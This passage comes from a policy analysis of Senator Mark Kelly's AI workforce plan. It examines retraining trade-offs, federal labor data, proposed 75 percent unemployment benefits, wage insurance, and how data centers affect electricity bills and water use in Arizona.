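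Letting people collect unemployment benefits while they start a business might be a better use of the fund's money than more classes on writing a business plan. In randomized trials around 1990, paying benefits this way increased self-employment in Washington and Massachusetts, and also raised total earnings in Massachusetts. Unlike a class, the benefits give new owners something to live on before their first customers pay.

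### Training for jobs that may not last

Kelly wants to train people for "in-demand" careers, but demand can change while they are still in class. Ten years ago, programming was among the safest recommendations for someone starting over. Yoder (2026) reports in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* that some office workers are now leaving for teaching, health care and the trades. But a person who gives up a good salary too early could lose more than AI would have cost them.

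Training for a job that may disappear can still make sense if it pays off soon enough. Suppose a course costs $10,000, keeps a worker from earning another $15,000, and then raises their pay by $6,000 a year. The worker breaks even after a little over four years. If AI replaces the job after three, they have lost $7,000. A $3,000 evening course with the same effect on pay would break even in six months. Uncertainty about how long a job will last is therefore a reason to prefer short courses and those that pay people while they learn, although short courses usually raise pay by less.

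Sector programs work partly because they teach specific skills, so an employer can see what the graduates are able to do. General skills, such as writing and math, have the advantage of remaining useful in many jobs. Eric Hanushek and colleagues (2017) found a similar trade-off in a comparison of 11 countries. People with vocational education found work more easily when young but were less likely to be working later in life, especially in countries with many apprenticeships. A sensible compromise would be to train people for a specific job now and let them come back for more training later. Kelly's individual training accounts could allow this if people could use them more than once.

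Uncertainty about AI is also a reason not to base all the spending on one forecast. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* expects uneven effects and recommends targeted, adaptable programs rather than sweeping ones. Heather Boushey, an economist who advised President Biden, views Kelly's bill more favorably in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World*, but she agrees that there is no consensus on how AI will affect workers. Fain reports that Rachel Lipson, who works on workforce policy, favors helping people early in their careers even if AI turns out to have a limited effect on jobs. One-on-one job advice would also be worth having even then, because it is cheap and a large trial has shown that it works.

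### Better data for choosing courses

The roadmap calls for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to collect data on skills gaps and the results of retraining, as well as better figures on AI and jobs. It also calls for the BLS to update the job classifications that officials use to decide which training to fund. The table shows what a college choosing which courses to offer can and can't learn from the main federal sources.

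| Source | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Employment and unemployment each month, by age and occupation | Reliable figures for young people in a single occupation |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Openings, hires, resignations and layoffs each month | Occupations, and whether AI played a part |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs and pay in about 830 occupations | Fast changes, because it combines three years of answers |
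| Employment Projections | Expected growth of occupations over ten years | Sudden changes in technology |
| National Longitudinal Surveys | The same people's jobs, pay and training over decades | Recent graduates, because the youngest group was born in 1980–84 |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses' use of AI | What happens to individual workers |

Forecasts are the least reliable guide when technology changes quickly. The BLS projected that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9 percent from 2023 to 2033. That may still happen, but a college that relied on the figure would have missed the fall in employment among young developers that the Stanford payroll study found. The agency generally assumes that new technology will affect jobs gradually, as it has in the past.

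Senator Mark Kelly's AI DATA Act would fill some of the gaps. He says it would require the Census Bureau to ask businesses every quarter for ten years about AI and its effects on their workforce. The Labor and Commerce departments would also publish a yearly report combining several sources. Kelly's announcement describes the turnover survey as covering occupations, but the survey's published figures are by industry, region and size of business. Adding occupations would be a real improvement, because figures by industry can't show that a bank is hiring electricians while it stops hiring analysts.

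Another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and improve the agency's forecasts of how automation affects occupations. It would also commission a study of rapid retraining, as Fortune (2026) reported.

For training, the most valuable addition might be to list each worker's occupation in the wage records that employers already send to the states every quarter. In most states, these records show what people earn but not what job they do. If they included occupations, a state could see within months instead of years whether people who took a course in medical coding found work as medical coders, and whether that work was disappearing.

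Records alone can't show whether a course caused someone to get a job. If 80 percent of graduates find work, the course may have helped them, or it may have admitted people who would have found work without it. When a program has more qualified applicants than places, it could admit them by lottery and use the wage records to compare the earnings of those who got a place with those who didn't. This would cost very little, and the fund could require it for its larger grants.

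## Higher unemployment benefits

Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, Roll Call reported. This would be a large increase in Arizona, his own state, where the highest benefit is $320 a week. The higher benefits could be the most expensive part of the bill, especially if they cover everyone who loses a job and not just people displaced by AI.

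### How unemployment insurance works now

The federal government sets basic requirements for unemployment insurance, and each state decides who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. Employers pay for regular benefits through a state tax on wages, usually at a higher rate if they have laid off more people. A separate federal tax funds administration and part of the extra weeks of benefits that some states offer when unemployment is high.

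State unemployment benefits typically replace about half of a worker's former wage, up to a weekly maximum that ranges from $235 in Mississippi to more than $1,000 in Massachusetts and Washington State. The average payment in 2024 was roughly $450 a week, and the average claimant collected for about 15 weeks. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and North Carolina stop at 12 when unemployment is low. Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive benefits, because many don't qualify and others never apply.

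Arizona pays about 52 percent of the weekly wage from a worker's best recent quarter, up to the $320 maximum. Someone working full time at the state's 2026 minimum wage of $15.15 an hour earns $606 a week and would get $315, only $5 less than a laid-off engineer. Benefits last up to 24 weeks when the state's unemployment rate is below 5 percent and 26 weeks otherwise. Arizona can't easily raise benefits without collecting more tax, since it taxes only the first $8,000 of each worker's yearly wages, while Washington State taxes more than $70,000.

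### Who would qualify for the 75 percent

The roadmap proposed "more generous unemployment insurance" as part of an "AI economic adjustment program". The Arizona Republic took this to mean aid for people whose work AI displaces, according to an excerpt in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*. The bill seems broader. Roll Call describes a general increase in benefits and doesn't mention any requirement about why someone lost their job. In an endorsement published by Kelly's office, Al Sharpton says the bill helps people who lose employment "through no fault of their own", which is the usual standard for unemployment insurance. The bill therefore probably covers everyone who qualifies for ordinary benefits, though neither description confirms this.

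Covering everyone who loses a job would be simpler than covering only people laid off because of AI. Under the narrower rule, claimants would have to wait for an official to decide what caused their layoff. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". But AI companies would then also pay for layoffs they didn't cause, such as those at a bakery that closed because its rent went up. That is hard to reconcile with Kelly's argument that companies should pay for the disruption they cause.

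### Whether there is a cap

Roll Call doesn't mention a maximum benefit in Kelly's bill, but a cap would make a large difference. Senator Bennet (2025), a Colorado Democrat, summarized a related bill that would also require states to replace 75 percent of wages for at least 26 weeks. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). Both would still let a state cap benefits, but the cap would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

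If Arizona's average wage is about $1,350 a week, roughly its recent level, these two bills would require the state's maximum unemployment benefit to be at least $900 a week. The table shows weekly benefits for workers with steady earnings.

| Former weekly wage | Arizona now | 75 percent, no cap | 75 percent, $900 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $312 | $450 | $450 |
| $1,000 | $320 | $750 | $750 |
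| $1,500 | $320 | $1,125 | $900 |
| $3,000 | $320 | $2,250 | $900 |

Over 26 weeks, the worker who earned $1,500 would get $29,250 without a cap and $23,400 with one. At Arizona's current maximum, the same worker gets $8,320, or $7,680 if benefits stop after 24 weeks.

Without a cap, someone who earned $3,000 a week could collect $58,500 in half a year, and few voters would want the fund to pay that much to people who could have saved. But with the $900 cap, anyone who had earned more than $1,200 a week would get less than the promised 75 percent. The cap would reduce benefits most for well-paid office workers, including many of the programmers and analysts whose jobs AI seems most able to do. A cap still seems right to me as a way to prioritize limited money, but Kelly could then no longer describe 75 percent as a minimum.

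### How states would carry it out

Congress could make the 75 percent rule a condition of a federal tax credit, as Bennet and Wyden propose. Employers owe a federal unemployment tax of $420 a year for most workers, but they get a credit of up to $378 if their state's law meets federal standards. If a state refused to raise benefits, nearly all its employers would lose the credit and pay more in federal tax. Wyden's bill would give states until January 2028 to comply.

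Under this method, state employer taxes would pay for the higher benefits unless Congress provided other money. Kelly wants the AI Horizon Fund to pay, so he might instead have the federal government sign agreements with states and reimburse them for the increase. Congress did this during the pandemic, and every state signed, but in 2021 about half of them, including Arizona, ended the extra payments early. A voluntary program could leave out workers in the states with the lowest benefits.

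Reimbursement would also favor states that pay little. For the worker who earned $1,500, Arizona would contribute $320 a week and the fund $805, while Massachusetts would contribute $750 and the fund $375. Arizona would have no reason to raise its benefit, and Massachusetts would have a reason to cut its benefit and let the fund make up the difference. Congress barred states from making such cuts during the pandemic, and Kelly's bill would need a similar rule.

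Some states would also need better computer systems. In 2020 Congress wanted to replace all of a typical worker's lost pay, but many state systems couldn't quickly calculate a different supplement for each person, so everyone got the same $600 a week on top of their regular benefit. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief by the advocacy group National Employment Law Project (NELP), argues that by the time Congress acted, it was too late for the broader reforms that bipartisan commissions had recommended. This is a good reason to settle the formula before large layoffs begin.

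### What it would cost

If one million people who had earned $1,500 a week all drew the full benefit for 26 weeks, they would receive $29.25 billion, nearly as much as the fund's initial $30 billion. Existing state benefits, at an average of $450 a week, would cover $11.7 billion of this, and the fund would pay the remaining $17.55 billion. If the average claimant found work after 15 weeks, the fund would pay about $10 billion.

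But the rule would be expensive even if AI displaced nobody. States paid roughly $35 billion in regular benefits in 2024, replacing a little over 40 percent of claimants' former pay. Without a cap, raising that to 75 percent for everyone would add about $25 billion to $30 billion a year, around three times what a 5 percent tax on the largest companies' online advertising might raise. Higher benefits for ordinary unemployment could therefore use up the initial appropriation in little more than a year, before the fund paid for any training or service jobs.

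### Effects on job search

The usual objection to higher benefits is that people will take longer to find work. The Arizona columnist Robert Robb raises it against the roadmap in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, warning that higher general benefits are a way to get a "stickier labor market".

Some evidence suggests that people stay on unemployment benefits longer when the benefits are higher. David Card and colleagues (2015) studied claims in Missouri, where benefits rise with past earnings until they reach a maximum. They checked whether the length of claims changed at the earnings level where benefits stop rising. Before the Great Recession, claims were about 3.5 percent longer when benefits were 10 percent higher. During the recession and its aftermath, they were 6.5 to 9 percent longer.

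Raising benefits from about 42 percent of former pay to 75 percent would increase them by nearly 80 percent. If the Missouri estimates held for such a large change, a 15-week claim would grow by three or four weeks under the lower estimate and by up to ten under the higher one. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the small differences the study measured. The increase in Arizona would be much larger than the national average.

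Not all of that extra time is wasted. Raj Chetty (2008) compared people who had savings or severance pay with people who didn't, and estimated that about 60 percent of the effect of benefits on time out of work came from relieving a shortage of cash. Someone who can't pay next month's rent may take the first job available, even if a better one would have come up two weeks later. The other 40 percent came from benefits making work less rewarding, which is closer to what Robb has in mind.

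The pandemic supplements were a much bigger test. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra (2020) calculated that with the extra $600 a week, 76 percent of eligible workers could collect more than they had earned, and the median worker's benefits came to 145 percent of former pay. Yet when these economists and others examined bank records, they found that the supplements had only a small effect on how quickly people found jobs.

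When some states cut off pandemic benefits in June 2021, Kyle Coombs and colleagues (2021) compared people there with similar people in states that kept paying them. By early August, only about one in eight of those who lost their benefits had found a job because of the cutoff. For every dollar of lost benefits, people earned about 5 cents more and spent 52 cents less.

These results are reassuring, but they come from 2020, when there were few jobs to find, many people feared infection, and people knew the supplements were temporary. A permanent 75 percent benefit in a normal economy might do more to discourage people from taking jobs. But it would leave almost everyone with less than their old pay, which the $600 supplement didn't.

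Kelly's roadmap suggests using a federal program that calls claimants in to review their job search and check that they still qualify. A program of this kind in Nevada combined the review with job-search help in one meeting. In a randomized evaluation, people assigned to it collected benefits for about three fewer weeks. If other states could match that result, it would offset much of the lower Missouri estimate.

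### Effects on spending and the next job

The evidence that benefits protect families is stronger. Jonathan Gruber (1997) found that food spending fell by about 7 percent when people lost their jobs, and estimated that it would have fallen by 22 percent without unemployment insurance. Ganong and Noel (2019) found in bank records that spending dropped by about 12 percent when benefits ran out, even though people could anticipate the date. That supports Kelly's 26-week minimum, which would more than double how long a worker in Florida can collect benefits. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* adds that longer benefits matter especially to older workers and Black workers, who on average take longer to find a job because of discrimination.

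Benefits also help local businesses. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* estimates that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of economic activity. That is plausible in a recession, when shops have idle staff and unsold goods, but too optimistic for normal times, when extra spending is more likely to raise prices or draw workers away from other businesses.

It is less clear that more generous benefits lead to better jobs. In Austria, Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber (2017) found that nine more weeks of eligibility raised wages in the next job by 0.5 percent. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2016) found that longer eligibility slightly lowered those wages, because each extra month out of work reduced them by about 0.8 percent. People who wait longer may get a better offer, but their skills and contacts fade in the meantime. Both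 studies concern how long benefits last, so they are only indirect evidence about paying more each week. The effects are small either way, so better jobs are not a good reason to support the 75 percent rule.

### Who would still get nothing

The higher benefit would not reach new graduates who have never had a job, most self-employed people, people who quit without a reason the state accepts, or anyone whose benefits have run out.

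Even graduates who find a job may not qualify if they lose it quickly. States usually count earnings from the first four of the last five completed quarters, and most require earnings in at least two of them. If someone starts work in July and is laid off the following January, only the earnings from July through September count, so six months of work may not be enough. Many states will count the most recent quarter for people who would otherwise fail the test, and Wyden's bill would require all states to do so. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that the bill would also allow up to 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent.

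Senator Bennet has proposed a separate jobseeker's allowance for people outside the system, including newcomers to the labor force, and Wyden's bill also includes one. A flat allowance of $250 a week, an arbitrary figure, would cost $6,500 per person over 26 weeks, or $6.5 billion for a million people. The allowance would be much cheaper than the 75 percent benefit and would reach the graduates Kelly says he is worried about.

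The main risk is fraud, because the state has no record of past wages to check. During the pandemic, Congress created a program for self-employed people and others who didn't qualify for regular benefits, and it initially let applicants certify their own eligibility. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud across all pandemic unemployment programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. An allowance for graduates could require a diploma and regular meetings with a job counselor, which would be harder to fake.

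### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a new job, even if it pays much less than the old one. Wage insurance then makes up part of the difference for a limited time. The version in Trade Adjustment Assistance lasted up to two years and paid at most $10,000.

This matters more if benefits are high. Suppose the worker who earned $1,500 a week is offered a job at $1,100. Under an uncapped 75 percent rule, the unemployment benefit is $1,125, so the worker would lose $25 a week by taking the job, and more after payroll taxes, which apply to wages but not to benefits. The state can stop paying people who refuse suitable work, but officials may not hear about the offer or may agree that the pay is too low. If wage insurance covered half the difference between the old and new wages, the worker would receive $1,300 a week by taking the job.

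Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimated that the trade program's wage insurance roughly paid for itself. A randomized trial in Canada in the 1990s was less encouraging. Displaced workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks could get three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years. The offer raised full-time employment by only about 4 percentage points and barely reduced the use of unemployment benefits.

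The economist Robert Litan co-wrote a wage insurance proposal in 2001. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) offers a plan, with cost estimates, for workers whom AI displaces.

Wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find any job, and it may encourage others to settle for work that wastes their skills. It also pays many people who would have taken the lower-paid job anyway. At the trade program's limit, it would cost the fund $10,000 for the worker in this example, while each week off unemployment benefits would save $1,125. It would have to get such workers back to work about nine weeks sooner, on average, to cover its cost through lower benefits alone.

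## Electricity, water and the cost of data centers

AI could also raise people's electricity bills, even if it doesn't affect their jobs. The roadmap proposes making companies pay for the power and water systems they need. That idea has spread well beyond Senator Mark Kelly, although his own bill seems to leave it out. Whether it works depends on how utilities set their prices.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

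Most American electric utilities are local monopolies, so public officials, usually a state commission, decide what they can charge. The utility adds up its yearly costs, which include fuel, staff, a share of what it spent on construction, and a return for its investors. The commission approves a total and divides it among households, businesses and industry, largely by how much electricity each group uses at the busiest hours. Dividing each group's share by the electricity it buys gives a price per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is about what a small electric heater uses in an hour.

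Suppose a utility has costs of $2 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays $1,000 a year. Then a new data center needs another 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and the utility spends $4 billion on a plant and lines to serve it. Recovering that money over 40 years adds $100 million to its annual costs, an 8 percent return adds $320 million in the first year, and fuel and staff add $150 million. The utility now has to collect $2.57 billion a year on sales of 24 billion kilowatt-hours. If everyone pays the same price, that price rises to 10.7 cents, and the household pays $71 more a year for the same electricity.

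| What happens | Household price | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 10.0 cents | $1,000 |
| New equipment costs $4 billion, everyone pays one price | 10.7 cents | $1,071 |
| New equipment costs $2 billion, everyone pays one price | 9.8 cents | $983 |
| New equipment costs $4 billion, the data center pays all its own costs | 10.0 cents | $1,000 |
| New equipment costs $4 billion, the data center never opens | 12.1 cents | $1,210 |

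The household's bill falls in the $2 billion case because the data center pays more than the 9 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs to serve, and the difference helps cover the utility's older costs. The household fares worst if the data center never opens, because the utility still has to pay for the equipment. Kelly calls such expenses "stranded costs".

The prices data centers pay are hard to track because large customers often negotiate their own rates. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that utilities are tempted to offer data centers discounts, because utilities compete to attract them and earn a return on whatever they build to serve them. Utility commissions often let the terms stay confidential, so outsiders can't check who pays for what.

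### Whether bills have gone up

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle (2025) compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew most, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. One example was North Dakota, where demand grew faster than in any other state, partly because of data centers. The researchers traced most price increases to other causes, such as replacing old poles and wires, repairing storm damage and paying more for natural gas.

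That is good evidence that data centers don't always raise prices, but it is weaker evidence about what households pay. A state's average price can fall when a huge customer joins on a cheap industrial rate, even if no household pays less. The data also end in 2024, and many utilities have since run short of spare capacity.

The clearest case of higher bills is the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. It includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price jumped from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year, and above $300 in the next two auctions. Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor, attributed nearly half the cost of the three higher-priced auctions, $23.1 billion, to data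 centers. Some of these hadn't been built yet, because the auctions rely on forecasts.

Prices can rise this way even if a data center pays for its own power line, because every plant in the auction gets the higher price, including plants that households finished paying for decades ago. Arizona's big utilities own or contract for most of their power instead of buying it through such an auction, so their customers would see the cost of data centers mostly when a utility asks to raise its rates.

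Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share under existing rates. They also projected that growth in the industry could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because of the cost of new power plants and lines. A data center can lower bills while a utility has power to spare, but additional ones may raise them if the utility has to build more capacity.

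Kelly blames infrastructure upgrades for much of the increase in Arizona, according to Broadband Breakfast. This fits the national findings, but a good part of the money goes to replacing worn-out equipment, which Arizonans would have had to pay for anyway.

### The roadmap's figures on electricity

Kelly writes that data centers use about 4 percent of the country's electricity. The figure comes from the Berkeley laboratory, which put the share at 4.4 percent in 2023. *Congresswoman Scholten Introduces Two Data Center Accountability Bills* (2026), published by Hillary Scholten's office in July 2026, still used the 2023 number, which shows how slowly good data appear. The share is almost certainly higher now.

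Kelly's figure of up to 12 percent by 2030 is high but not extreme. The Berkeley researchers projected between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The International Energy Agency's main forecast in 2025 was lower, at about 426 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, or roughly 9 percent.

Kelly also warns that the country will need over 50 gigawatts of new generation within five years, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. His endnote credits the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit, but links to a report by Bloom Energy, a company that sells fuel cells to data centers. The figure is at least consistent with his others. Fifty gigawatts running around the clock would produce about 440 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or a tenth of what the country uses. That would bring data centers' share to slightly more than 12 percent. The International Energy Agency's forecast implies only about half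 as much growth.

Data centers could add 50 gigawatts of demand without requiring 50 gigawatts of new plants, depending on when they use power. Utilities build for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and many plants sit idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated that the existing system could serve another 76 gigawatts if the new customers cut their use during peak hours, giving up only 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity. They didn't model bottlenecks in the power lines, so the real figure is probably lower.

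### Making data centers pay through special rates

Kelly asks for "financing mechanisms" that let utilities raise money quickly without charging data centers' neighbors, but doesn't specify them. States have already tried one, a separate rate for very large customers. Since July 2025, regulators have required new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13.

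Developers often ask several utilities for the same power while they look for a site, and binding contracts make that expensive. The 16 gigawatts that Kelly said companies want around Phoenix may include such duplicate requests. If half of that demand is speculative and utilities build for all of it, other customers would have to pay for a lot of unused equipment.

A 12-year contract still leaves other customers at risk. In the example above, the utility would have recovered $1.2 billion of its $4 billion when the contract ended. If the data center then closed, other customers could owe the remaining $2.8 billion. A longer contract or a large deposit would reduce that risk.

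On 4 March 2026 President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which major technology companies agreed to supply power for their own data centers. Kelly called it a "handshake deal". He has a point, because a household whose bill goes up can't enforce the pledge. It is too early to see any effect on rates.

A bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would go a little further by making state regulators consider charging data centers of 100 megawatts or more the full cost of the plants and lines they need, Broadband Breakfast reported in July. It also calls for upfront financial guarantees in case demand changes after the utility builds, according to Congresswoman Julie Fedorchak's office (2026). States could still reject the standard after considering it. *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill 417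 to 3 in September. A Senate Democrat then blocked it for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Without waiting for Congress, Pennsylvania's House voted in March to make data centers cover the costs they add, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and Oklahoma's Senate unanimously passed a similar measure, according to The McCarville Report's *Senate Backs Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill*.

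Kelly originally wanted the AI Horizon Fund to pay for some of the grid. A special rate works better for a line that serves one data center because it charges the company that needs the line, whereas the fund could use a tax on Meta's advertising to connect an Amazon data center. A developer that doesn't pay for its own line also has less reason to choose a site where power is cheap to deliver.

The fund would probably be too small as well. At roughly $2 billion per gigawatt, a low price for a new gas plant, the 16 gigawatts for Phoenix would cost $32 billion, more than the bill's initial $30 billion for the whole country. The fund would make more sense for things that many people share, such as a line that also serves a growing town. Leaving infrastructure out of the bill may therefore have been sensible, if states fix their rates. Other lawmakers would tax the energy that data centers use.

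### Batteries, clean energy, permits and reporting

The roadmap recommends that data centers use batteries and backup generators to help the grid during heat waves and emergencies. In May 2025, the start-up Emerald AI ran a small test of a similar idea in Phoenix with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility Salt River Project. It slowed down less urgent computing on 256 AI chips during a period of high electricity demand. The chips used 25 percent less power for three hours, and the company reported that the urgent work ran normally. It is unclear how widely this approach can be used, because a large data center may have hundreds of thousands of chips and the customers who rent them may not accept delays. Most backup generators burn diesel, and air quality rules limit how often they can run.

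Clean energy is slower. Kelly writes that solar power and batteries can't reliably supply the AI industry on their own, so he also wants more geothermal and nuclear power. One model for paying for it comes from Nevada, where Google agreed with the utility NV Energy to buy power from a 115-megawatt geothermal project at a price meant to protect other customers from the extra cost. But the project covers only a small part of the demand from large data centers, and new nuclear plants often take a decade or more. Kelly and two Republicans introduced a bill that would let builders use ordinary commercial concrete and steel in parts of a nuclear plant that don't affect safety, according to his office's announcement, *Kelly, Lummis, Donalds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Cut Nuclear Construction Costs*. The bill might save money on future plants but won't do much for Phoenix by 2030.

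Faster permits would help only where permitting causes the delay. A utility that can't get a gas turbine for several years gains little from an early permit, and the roadmap cites an article about rising costs and waiting times for gas plants. Faster permitting can also work against Kelly's other aims if residents have less time to object.

Public reporting costs little by comparison, and secrecy has been a problem. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google used there. After the city gave in, the public learned that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Arizona's Senate has approved a requirement for big utilities to report data centers' electricity use every six months, according to Construction Reporter's *Arizona Senate Passes Bill Requiring More Detailed Information*. In Congress, Senator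 Richard Durbin of Illinois has proposed yearly reports on energy and water from sites with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*. Such reports wouldn't directly lower anyone's bill, but regulators need to know data centers' share before they can charge them for it.

### Water in Arizona

Kelly writes that one data center can use five million gallons of water a day for cooling, as much as 10,000 to 50,000 people need. Five million gallons is possible but far from typical. The Berkeley researchers estimated that all American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, or 47 million a day. Ten sites using five million gallons each would exceed that. The Google site that consumed the most water in 2024, in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used just under three million gallons a day. The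 comparison with people is also loose, since 10,000 people would each have to use 500 gallons a day, about six times what Americans use at home.

Data centers are still a minor user of water in Arizona. The news site Circle of Blue estimated that those in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12 percent of the county's total. Golf courses use about thirty times as much. The data centers' use works out to about 2.5 million gallons a day. A planned pipe for recycled water in Buckeye, west of Phoenix, would save about that much groundwater, according to an estimate in *Kelly-Shaped Bill to Secure Arizona's Water Future Clears Committee*, from Kelly's office. The water bill would authorize $20 million for the pipe.

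People still object to data centers, with some reason. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes called for a statewide pause on new ones after the federal government cut the state's Colorado River supply by almost 30 percent, according to her office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*. She also cited rising energy bills. A data center that uses a small share of the county's water can still use a large share of one town's, and companies want to expand the industry several times over while farms and cities are using less water.

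Saving water can also mean using more electricity. Evaporating water is an efficient way to cool a building in dry heat. Systems that use almost no water generally need more power, especially on summer afternoons, when demand on Arizona's grid is highest. Many power plants use water too, so generating the extra electricity may offset some of the water saved.

The developer of Project Blue, a large data center planned near Tucson, offered to build a pipeline for recycled water if the city annexed the site. Residents packed public meetings, angry that they had learned of the plan so late and that officials had signed secrecy agreements. The city council unanimously rejected the plan in August 2025. The developer then switched to a design that uses far less water and pursued the project outside the city, with power from the same utility. Tucson did not have to supply the water, but it lost its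 main leverage over the project. Pima County, which had sold the land, later changed its policy on secrecy agreements, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

Priest (2026) writes in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona's new Democratic trifecta* that the backlash helped Democrats win control of both the legislature and the governor's office in November 2026, and expects the party to disagree about what to do next. A strict law might be expensive, because under Proposition 207 governments may have to compensate owners when a land use rule lowers the value of their property, according to the Arizona Daily Star in *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* (2026).

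### Kelly's separate bill on communities

In 2026, Kelly previewed a second bill, which responds to fights like the one in Tucson, at the American AI Festival, run by the group Seed AI. "If you want to build faster, you've got to talk to the local community," he said, according to his office's *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation*. Developers and residents would meet at the start of a project to discuss what it means for energy, water, infrastructure and jobs. The developer would then commit to benefits such as local hiring, paying for infrastructure and keeping utility rates low. Kelly also promised public input, clear timelines and enforceable agreements. He did not name the bill, and there is no sign that he has introduced it.

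An agreement would suit Arizona fairly well, because an owner who accepts conditions voluntarily has weaker grounds to claim compensation than one subject to a new rule. Early talks might also have prevented some of the anger over Project Blue. But a town with a small legal staff would be negotiating with some of the world's richest companies, and a developer that finds the terms too demanding can go to another town.

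Kelly hasn't explained what would make developers sign. Under a House bill by Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, developers would lose federal tax incentives unless they filed a binding community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

The promise to keep utility rates low is the hardest to enforce. A developer can pay for a water pipe or hire local electricians, but neither it nor the town sets the price of electricity. A utility usually charges the same rates across a service area that covers many towns, including some that had no chance to negotiate. An agreement could commit the developer to paying the full cost of its power and to staying long enough to cover it, but the state's regulators would still have to put those terms into the utility's rates.

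## Rules for AI at work and safety testing

Most of Kelly's plan raises or spends money, but some of the roadmap's recommendations would limit how companies use AI on their staff and when they can release new models. These rules would cost the Treasury little and wouldn't have to wait for a new tax. Even so, Roll Call's account of the bill doesn't mention any of them.

### A say for workers

In the roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly asks employers to talk with workers and unions about how they use AI and what data they collect. He calls union bargaining power "essential" for workers to benefit, but he recommends only "incentivizing" this collaboration, and an employer could turn the incentive down.

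American law gives a say over AI at work mostly to people who already have a union. Their employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that a company needn't bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects, such as severance pay. It is unclear when replacing staff with AI falls under that exception. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and the rest generally have no right to be consulted. A 1935 law against company-controlled unions also bars many of the staff committees that employers might set up to negotiate over AI.

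Strong unions have won protections from new technology. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's writers won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. Las Vegas hotel workers won severance of $2,000 per year of service for anyone who loses a job to new technology. But a strike can shut a hotel or a film set within days, while a strike by clerks whom AI is about to replace would worry their employer much less.

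In Germany, where staff have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor them. An arbitration panel settles disputes, so staff don't have to rely on strikes. Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer (2022) reviewed studies of worker representation in Europe and found mostly small or no effects on wages, productivity and profits. This suggests that employers exaggerate how much such rules slow them down, and that supporters exaggerate the benefits.

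Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praises the bill for "putting working people at the table for responsible implementation", in a statement published by Senator Mark Kelly. The only such body that Roll Call describes is the council overseeing the fund, and a seat on it would not give a warehouse worker any say over the software that sets the pace of the work.

### Surveillance and automated management

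Employers can use software to log keystrokes, score phone calls, assign shifts and decide whom to fire. The roadmap calls for "clear guidance and guardrails" against intrusive surveillance and abusive automated management, but doesn't define either.

Federal law allows most of this. A 1986 law on electronic privacy generally lets employers monitor their own systems if staff consent or there is a business reason. Discrimination law applies to decisions by software as well as by managers, but no general federal law requires a person to review an automated firing. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred employers from firing people on the basis of software alone, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling its restrictions too broad.

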